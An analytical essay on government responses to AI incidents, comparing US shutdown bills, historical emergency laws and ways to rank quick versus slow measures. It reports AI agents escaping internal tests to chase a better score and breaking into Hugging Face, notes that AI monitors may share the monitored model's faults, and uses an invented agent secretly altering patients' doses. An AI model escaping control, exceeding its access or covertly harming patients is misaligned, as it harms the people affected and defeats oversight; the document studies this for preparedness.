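States can act when Congress doesn't. In 2026 Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting. Democrats will have full control of six more state governments after the November elections, which should make similar laws easier to pass there.

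Some states can change the law very quickly. A California law can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it as an urgent measure, and California matters more than most states because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there. Texas, by contrast, normally holds a legislative session only every other year. But no state has the federal government's access to secret intelligence, and none can negotiate with China about an AI agent that has spread there.

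The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, might cancel this work if passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the bill's pre-emption clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have limited pre-emption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the version introduced in July has no time limit. States could still regulate how hospitals or employers use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy. For example, Illinois could ban its hospitals from using a particular AI agent but couldn't make the developer hire an auditor.

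The wording is also unclear. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A court would have to decide whether a law from 2025 is new, which could take longer than passing the bill did.

Keeping a state law that works is better than giving it up for a federal law that hasn't passed, although supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a developer that has to satisfy 50 auditors may spend more time on paperwork than on safety. Many Democrats also seem unwilling to give up state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. After an incident, companies will probably offer to accept a federal law in return for pre-emption. Legislators should decide beforehand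 what they would give up, and a time limit like the one in the June draft would reduce the harm from a mistake.

### Three federal bills compared

The table describes the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, and the American AI Security Act as MeriTalk summarised it in November.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies that offer others an AI system whose training needed over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the previous year | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest spenders | Developers of "covered" foundation models, which the Commerce Department would define |
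| What it requires | The ability to restrict or shut down the system, and incident reports | Safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports and, for the largest developers, continuous outside assessment | Access for the National Security Agency (NSA) before release or after a major change |
| Who can order a halt | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Nobody after release, but a release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
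| Deadlines | Rules within 90 days, incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Review within 30 days, plus a possible 30 more |
| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | $1 million a day for most duties; $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for defying an order | None in MeriTalk's summary |

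The Kill Switch Act covers few companies. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith called the revenue threshold very high and said it should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, and the order has no end date. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is automatically denied.

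The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act before any harm occurs and gives companies more protection. A first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by showing that the danger still exists. The order covers models that the company makes by modifying the dangerous one or training on its outputs, so the company can't get around it by renaming its product.

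The American AI Security Act is mainly about prevention. If the government misses its deadline for reviewing a model, the company may release the model anyway. That is fair to companies, but if the NSA were too understaffed to meet the deadline, companies could release models without a review.

The bills could also conflict. A clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, unless another law expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both unchanged, a developer could ask a court to cancel a homeland security order because of that clause. The clause could also block a repeat of the export controls of June 2026. This conflict should be resolved before an emergency, when two departments might lose the first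 hours arguing about it.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July breach?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was a ready proposal, not a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, but the draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off, when the public knew nothing about the attack. The bill's text also shows that the proposal was not prompted by the break-in.

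The bill applies to a company only if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI wasn't selling the prototype that carried out most of the attack. Even a model that is on sale may not be covered at first. A model first sold in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a strict reading the bill wouldn't apply to it until January 2027. A judge might avoid this odd result by treating several versions of a model as one technology.

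The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole attack was part of a test, because the agents were trying to get a better score. The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers weren't in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might well win.

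CISA, which would write the detailed rules, could fix only part of this. The bill lets it change the definitions of covered companies and covered technology. It does not let CISA decide which incidents count, although Roll Call's article says it does. Only Congress could change the testing exception.

The exception is useful because researchers provoke bad behaviour every day, and companies would have a reason to test less if each case counted as an incident. One extra sentence could keep this protection but end the exception when a system reaches a computer outside the test.

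The FRONTIER Act would do better on reporting. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, and OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened. It also covers internal use. But the commerce secretary could order a halt only if the model posed a threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. A break-in at a software platform might not qualify. The American AI Security Act wouldn't have applied to the prototype until OpenAI prepared to release it.

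This suggests that any ministry with a draft bill should run a simple test, asking a lawyer who dislikes the bill to argue that each of the last five serious incidents falls outside its scope.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The act expanded the government's powers to watch suspects, collect records and trace money.

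Much of the USA PATRIOT Act predated the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department had wanted some of the surveillance powers for years, and the part on money laundering drew on bills that had stalled in 2000. The administration could therefore send Congress a detailed proposal about a week after the attacks.

Members had little time to examine the result. The House Judiciary Committee worked out a compromise and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's. The House passed that version on 12 October, a few hours after most members could first read it. Later that month, letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices. The final bill passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1, without the usual committee report to explain it.

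Parts of the act addressed the cause of the disaster. Intelligence officers and criminal investigators had failed to share what they knew, and the act made sharing easier. But the act also included powers that had little to do with the disaster, such as allowing police to search a home and tell the owner later, in any kind of criminal case. By 2013 judges were reporting about 11,000 requests a year for such warrants and extensions, of which about 50 concerned terrorism.

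Some members insisted on sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sixteen surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005. The delayed searches had no expiry date, and neither did the expanded "national security letters", which let the FBI demand certain records without asking a judge.

The sunset clauses made Congress review the act, but in 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. More usefully, the review led Congress to order the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, a power that had no sunset clause. He found that the FBI had made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004, and that it had broken its own rules in many cases.

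One of the two provisions that kept an expiry date let the government obtain business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the provision several times before the public learned of the bulk collection in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics a strong bargaining position, but for years most of them didn't know the collection was happening.

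### Rules for drafting in a hurry

An emergency law should deal with the cause that investigators have found and leave everything else to a later bill. If an agent escaped from an internal test, the law should cover internal tests. Powers to control chip exports or search homes more easily may be justified, but they can wait for a normal debate. If investigators don't know the cause yet, the law can allow a short suspension and order companies to preserve evidence.

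The law should leave technical details to a regulator, within limits. Both shutdown bills contain numbers that can go wrong. The Kill Switch Act sets a $100 million threshold based on the market price of the computing used to train a model, and that price tends to fall. If it falls by 30% a year, computing that costs $150 million now would cost $105 million after one year and $73.5 million after two. If officials use current prices, a model trained with that much computing would drop below the threshold without becoming any safer, although CISA could correct this in its yearly update.

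The FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault, because it sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise it but never lower it. Better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires, so dangerous models could soon fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it. A regulator should be able to raise or lower such a threshold after telling the legislature why.

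Even careful drafters make mistakes when they hurry. The FRONTIER Act refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. One of these references helps determine which companies the act covers. A judge would probably understand what Congress meant, but a company with good lawyers might use the error to gain a few months of delay.

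A review should have a named reviewer, a set date, and access to secret records. The PATRIOT Act's history suggests that legislators need the review's findings well before they vote on renewal, perhaps six months ahead. For a shutdown power, the reviewer should ask how often officials used it, how long each order lasted, and whether the danger was real.

### When laws expire

Many people who worry about emergency powers want every such law to have an expiry date. The usual objection is that a useful law may then lapse because people have stopped paying attention. For example, the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, because Congress didn't renew it. In July 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost its power to inspect high-risk chemical plants, although the House had just voted 409 to 1 to keep it. One senator objected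 to a quick renewal, and the programme had still not been restored two years later.

A third case, close to AI, is a 2015 law that protects companies from certain legal risks when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, then renewed it for a short period. The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have extended it to 2035, but Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was stuck. Although hardly anyone in Congress wanted to abolish these protections, a company deciding whether to warn its competitors about a rogue agent couldn't be sure that they would exist next year.

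How long a law should last probably depends on what it does. A power to shut down a company's product can do a lot of damage if misused, so it should expire after two or three years. Duties to report incidents and accept audits are much less dangerous. They should continue until the legislature repeals them, because if they lapsed and the ministry lost its inspectors, a vote to renew the duties wouldn't bring the inspectors back. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act makes this distinction, since neither has an expiry date, although individual orders under the FRONTIER Act do expire.

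A government might need a shutdown power within hours, so the power shouldn't lapse just because the legislature didn't vote on renewing it in time. The law could extend it once, for 90 days, if there has been no vote by the expiry date. It could also require the vote to take place in a year without a national election.

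## How can responders choose the fastest measures they can trust?

Responders should begin with a quick measure that is likely to help regardless of what caused the incident. On the same day, they should start work on slower measures that would prevent more harm. Before acting, they should write down what evidence would make them stop. The US government skipped that step in 1976, when it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu pandemic that never came.

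### Six tests for a measure

By the first evening after the invented blackout, the energy minister might have a dozen proposals on her desk, from new passwords to a ban on AI agents. She could ask six questions about each of them:

1. How long is the time to effect, from her decision until the risk falls?
2. How likely is the measure to work?
3. If it works, how much of the harm does it prevent?
4. What does it cost if the diagnosis is wrong, and who pays?
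5. How quickly can she reverse it, and what damage would remain?
6. Does it work under every cause that investigators still think plausible?

Announcing a measure can make its time to effect look shorter than it is. If the minister orders manual switches for every substation on Monday and the supplier delivers them in March, the order doesn't make anyone safer until March.

The more harm a mistaken measure would do, the more evidence a responder needs before using it. She can tell 200 companies to change their passwords because of a rumour, since a false alarm would waste only a few hours of work. Disconnecting a model from hospitals could kill patients, so she would want better evidence, or staff who are ready to do the model's work themselves.

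Responders can easily neglect the question about causes when one explanation seems likely. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that the agent acted on its own and a 40% chance that a criminal gang directed it. Switching off the model has a 90% chance of ending the danger if the agent acted alone, but only a 30% chance if a gang directed it, because the gang could move to another model. Its overall chance of working is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. Cutting the grid's controls off from outside networks might have a 70% chance in both cases, which would make it the slightly better choice overall, even though it is worse under the most likely explanation. The better choice may change as investigators learn more.

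### Comparing speed with strength

A simple formula can help to compare a quick, weak measure with a slow, strong one:

Avoided loss = p × r × h × L × (T − d)

Here p is the probability that the measure works, r is the share of harm it prevents if it works, h is the number of incidents per month and L is the loss per incident. T is the number of months the government is planning for, and d is the delay before the measure takes effect. If d is longer than T, the measure prevents no harm in that period.

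Take two invented measures against cyberattacks by AI agents. Security guidance has an 80% chance of working and would prevent 20% of the harm, starting after two weeks (p = 0.8, r = 0.2, d = 0.5). A law that requires a licence for the most capable agents has a 50% chance of working and would prevent 60% of the harm, but only after a year (p = 0.5, r = 0.6, d = 12). They prevent equal losses when

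0.16 × (T − 0.5) = 0.30 × (T − 12), so T ≈ 25.

Guidance prevents more harm over any period up to about 25 months, and the law prevents more over longer periods. The number and cost of incidents don't affect this threshold, because h and L are the same for both measures.

The table shows avoided losses in millions of dollars, assuming two incidents a month costing $50 million each. The last row is based on the further assumptions that the measures succeed or fail independently and that the law prevents the same share of any harm that remains after the guidance.

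| | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 184 | 376 | 568 | 952 |
| Law only | 0 | 360 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Both | 184 | 678 | 1,173 | 2,162 |

Over two years, doing both prevents almost twice as much harm as either measure alone. The two measures also need different people, so a cybersecurity agency can write the guidance while parliament debates the bill. It would be a mistake for a ministry to finish the guidance before starting on the law. If it does both, each month's delay to the law costs about $25 million, compared with about $16 million for the guidance.

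Preparation changes the result a great deal. If a finished draft cuts the law's delay from twelve months to four, the law overtakes the guidance after eight months. If the bill stalls and takes two years, the law doesn't overtake the guidance until about month 51.

The comparison so far assumes that the number of incidents stays constant. If it grows by 5% a month, the law overtakes the guidance after about 20 months, and if it grows by 10%, after about 18, because more of the incidents happen once the law is in force. But fast growth could mean that agents are changing quickly, and a law written for this year's agents may not cover next year's. If the law prevents 40% of the harm instead of 60%, and incidents don't grow, it takes about 58 months to overtake the guidance.

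The formula leaves out the cost of the measures, which a finance ministry would subtract. More seriously, it treats every incident as recoverable. If one of next year's incidents is unrecoverable, a law that takes effect afterwards will be worthless, however good its five-year average looks. Nobody knows p and r for a law on AI agents, so a ministry should try several plausible values and see whether the ranking of the measures changes. If it does, that is another reason to start both.

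### Capabilities that help in many crises

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking dangers according to their likelihood and impact. A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) uses this case to argue that governments should instead start with what they need to be able to do across many scenarios, because even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted.

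Their method has three steps. They collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, AI-enabled biological threats, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and concentration of power. To get variety, they choose three yes-or-no features for each class, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. This helps keep one kind of scenario from dominating, as happened in American disaster planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios once involved terrorism.

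They then list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, assessors decide whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

Finally, a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it favours capabilities that help at least partly in many scenarios without severe side effects. Under other rules, it counts only capabilities that change the outcome of the crisis, do almost no harm to third parties, have no substitute, or matter in the worst cases.

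In a pilot, coordination among institutions and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, so governments could start on both without first settling how likely each disaster is. But coordination passed the strictest test, changing the outcome, in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed model did so in 32%, the highest share of any capability. In the formula's terms, coordination has a good chance of helping a little, while containment helps less often but much more when it does. A government that only appoints coordinators will still have no way to stop a deployed model.

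The pilot also compared what each kind of crisis demands with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference seems plausible, since health ministries and cyber agencies already have laboratories, staff and telephone lists. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed were indispensable.

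These numbers are very provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. Where no government has ever acted, a rating is an informed guess. The method also doesn't address when to invest in a capability or whether a particular government already has it.

The study's easiest advice to follow doesn't depend much on the scores. A government can decide now which institution leads in each kind of crisis and check whether its officials know the right people at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators.

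### Measures for three kinds of incident

The quickest measures against cyberattacks are ordinary ones. The water utility in Monterrey survived an AI-assisted attack because it had changed its default passwords, and Plymouth ran its water towers by hand when communications failed. These measures work whether the attacker is a gang, a foreign state or an AI agent that nobody directed.

Over some months, better monitoring and AI-assisted defence could help more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if AI systems took over AI research and progress suddenly accelerated, cyber defences might keep pace with attacks, because both are largely digital and AI can speed up both. A bank is more likely to keep pace than a small water utility with one part-time technician.

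Biological defence is harder to accelerate. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture and transport a vaccine, then inject each person. Even Operation Warp Speed, which had a known target, took about seven months to deliver its first vaccines. In the first days, a health ministry depends on detection, masks it already owns and staff who know how to use them.

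After a loss of control, the fastest measures are to halt the system, cut its connections and replace any passwords it may have stolen. Slower ones include better-isolated test environments and independent testing. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for both in October 2026. They wanted the government's testing centre to write standards, and national laboratories to test models for attempts to escape. The senators wrote that hundreds of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and possibly tens of thousands, might have gone unnoticed for months. If so, even responders who could halt agents immediately would often act too late, because they wouldn't know about the break-ins.

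Chris Painter of METR told Congress that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems because there are too many agents for people to watch. AI monitoring is fast, but if the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, they may share the same fault. A government that relies on AI monitoring for speed should also use a simple physical limit, such as running the agent on a machine with no internet connection.

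In the table, "moderate" means a measure has worked in at least one comparable case or people understand well why it should work. "Weak" means the support is mainly an argument or a plan. Hardly any of the measures listed have a measured effect on AI incidents.

| Incident | Speed | Measures | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Days | Change passwords, disconnect exposed equipment, switch to manual control | Monterrey and Plymouth | Moderate |
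| Cyber | Months | More monitoring, AI-assisted defence | Chan and colleagues' argument that digital defences can keep pace | Weak |
| Cyber | Years | Replace old control systems, set security standards | Known weaknesses of old equipment | Moderate |
| Biological | Days | Alert laboratories and hospitals, hand out stockpiled masks, restrict the model involved | Laboratories identified the 1976 flu strain about nine days after getting samples | Moderate for detection, weak for restricting a model |
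| Biological | Months | Develop and distribute a vaccine | Operation Warp Speed | Strong if scientists know the target |
| Biological | Years | Cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, better medicines | How diseases spread, whoever made them | Moderate |
| Loss of control | Days | Halt the system, cut its connections, replace stolen credentials | Hugging Face cut the agents off in two days | Moderate for known copies, weak for hidden ones |
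| Loss of control | Months | Isolated tests, outside evaluators, ways to pause particular research tasks | Proposals after the 2026 incidents | Weak |
| Loss of control | Years | Licensing, verified international limits, research on making AI systems safe | Nobody has a test that would show success | Weak |

Measures that take years are the easiest to postpone, but Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards would come too late if governments started them only after dangerous abilities had arrived. A ministry that gets all its money and attention in the first month should therefore spend some of both on the slow measures in the bottom rows of each group.

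### Halting the affected system

A temporary halt is usually the best first measure when a particular AI system may still be doing harm. It takes effect quickly, is mostly reversible, and gives investigators a system that has stopped changing. Governments have the legal power to order a halt only in some cases, but developers will often agree to one.

A halt can fail if it ends too soon, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Staff restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal software store, and the main attack on Hugging Face began four days later. They had repaired the damage without understanding why the agents had caused it. A halt should therefore continue until someone has explained the behaviour and shown that the repair deals with it, even if the damaged systems are already working again.

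The halt also has to cover every copy of the model. OpenAI had to stop another version from the same model family eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If a pharmacy chain turns off its prescribing agent, hospitals that use the same model need at least a warning, and perhaps a pharmacist to check every dose.

Some halts will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a three-day halt costs $10 million, an incident left alone would cost $100 million, and the halt would prevent 80% of that loss. The halt is worth ordering if the chance that the alarm is real is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 12.5%, so a regulator would break even if seven out of eight alarms were false.

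In practice, such frequent errors couldn't continue for long. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to certain events. A hospital could then learn before a crisis that its cloud provider plans to cut off a suspicious agent within an hour, while the hospital's own plan needs a day's notice.

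### Should a government pause AI development more widely?

An incident may also lead to calls for a pause at every company that develops frontier models, which is very different from halting one system. If an agent built on an existing model has caused a blackout, stopping the training of new models won't restore power or remove any copies of the agent. A broad pause helps only by giving people more time to deal with the larger danger that the incident has revealed.

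Anthropic offered a small, voluntary example in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that no incident prompted the decision.

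The company seems to be using the time for serious work on safety and security. It has moved dozens of engineers there from improving the model's abilities, and more than 100 other employees are joining them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

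Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. If another year of careful work would be enough, the United States might barely manage a slowdown alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than a 12-month lead allows, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably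 necessary. He seems right that the argument for a long pause depends on China, though a pause that begins before any deal would give China a reason to wait and catch up.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, although his company earns more when others build more. Competitors who agree to slow down might also break antitrust law. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A government order would avoid that problem, but Chan and colleagues warn that badly written powers might let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

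As an emergency measure, a broad, open-ended pause does badly on most of the six tests. A government with the power to order one could do so within days, but a mistaken pause would do serious harm, and a lost lead would be hard to recover. A pause also would not stop criminals from using a model they have already downloaded. The case for it is strongest if the incident shows a fault that several developers' models share and that gets worse as models become more capable.

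A narrower pause could work better in those circumstances. Amodei suggests a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. A regulator could extend it, and some safety work would be exempt. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare ways to pause particular kinds of automated AI research. With such a rule ready, a government could apply it to all frontier developers for a few weeks while investigators checked each one for the same fault. A pause lasting years, which Lifland wants, would need a treaty, and governments can't negotiate one in the week after a disaster.

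### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976, laboratories found a new flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. More than 200 recruits had caught the virus, which resembled the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. In March an advisory committee recommended vaccinating the public, and President Gerald Ford agreed. Congress had approved $135 million by 12 April, two months after the discovery.

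The government had good reason to hurry. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the roosters were due for slaughter, and that without them production couldn't resume for several months. David Sencer ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and had proposed the programme.

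The health department expected 200 million doses by the end of November. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of the government's audit office (GAO), found that the first deliveries slipped from July to October, mainly because nobody had settled who would pay if the vaccine harmed people. Production ended about 43 million doses short. According to GAO, the department had set aside $100 million for vaccine and only $26 million for the states, which had to organise the injections.

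Once the vaccine arrived, the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but there was no outbreak. Meanwhile, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December.

Between October and late January, doctors reported 1,098 cases, and 532 of these patients had recently received the vaccine. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 extra cases. By December 1978, the government had paid about $36,600 on 11 claims. People had filed another 3,329 claims for about $3.16 billion, more than 23 times the programme's original budget, and most were still pending, according to GAO.

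Begley (1977), in *The Failure of the 1976 Swine Influenza Immunization Program*, argues that the programme was an overreaction in its size and speed, and that it increased mistrust of vaccination. Sencer and Millar reply that it is better to do too much than too little when lives are at stake. They feared that if they waited for a second outbreak, the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate people. Their fear was reasonable, because new flu strains had reached every major part of the world within six months in 1957 and 1968.

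Besides vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, the government could have made the vaccine and stored it, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. *Reflections*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study of the affair, argues that officials should have separated the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to inject it. They had to make the first within about two weeks, but could have waited months to make the second. The government could have announced in advance what would trigger vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials later said that they could have vaccinated people within two months of such a trigger. Some people would have caught the virus in those two months, but storing the vaccine would still have been much less risky than having none.

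### Setting review points in advance

Staats recommended that the health department set points at which it would formally reconsider such a programme. Sencer objected that officials had already reconsidered it three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that the first two reviews had achieved little because nobody had written down what the original decision assumed. Officials had told Ford that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, and nothing that happened by August could have contradicted that.

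A list of the programme's assumptions would have given the reviewers something to check. Among other things, the programme relied on one dose being enough for everybody, finishing within three months and not needing a new liability law. By August, trials had shown that one dose didn't protect children, and Congress had had to pass a liability law. Both were good reasons to reconsider the plan, even though neither made a pandemic less likely.

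Officials also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic because they thought it would be unscientific. *Reflections* argues that a rough number is still useful. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, they have to explain the difference, and the decision-maker learns what they disagree about. *Reflections* suggests asking experts who won't give numbers what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

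Ford's personal involvement made the programme harder to stop, as Sencer and Millar acknowledge. He had announced it himself and been photographed getting the vaccine. An emergency measure is easier to reverse if a regulator announces it along with the date of the first review. The CDC's system for detecting the vaccine's side effects worked well, finding the nerve disorder within weeks. Responders to an AI incident should likewise watch for harm from their own measures, such as patients getting the wrong medicine because a hospital's AI agent has been switched off.

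Anthropic's delay has a review point in January, when the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. That is better than no date, but the company will be judging itself. A government could be more precise. In the invented case in which a pharmacy chain's agent secretly changed patients' doses, the health minister might halt the agent and set these reviews:

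| Day | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Have inspectors found altered doses at hospitals that use the same model? | Halt those agents too | Keep the halt to the pharmacy chain |
| 14 | Did a person tell the agent to change the doses? | Call the police and check other users' instructions | Have pharmacists check every dose wherever the model is in use |
| 45 | Has an outside evaluator reproduced the fault and confirmed the repair? | Restart in ten pharmacies, with staff checking the results | Keep the agent off and help the chain replace it |

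She should publish the table on the day she announces the halt. Otherwise, people may think she gave in to the company if she ends the halt early, or panicked if she extends it.
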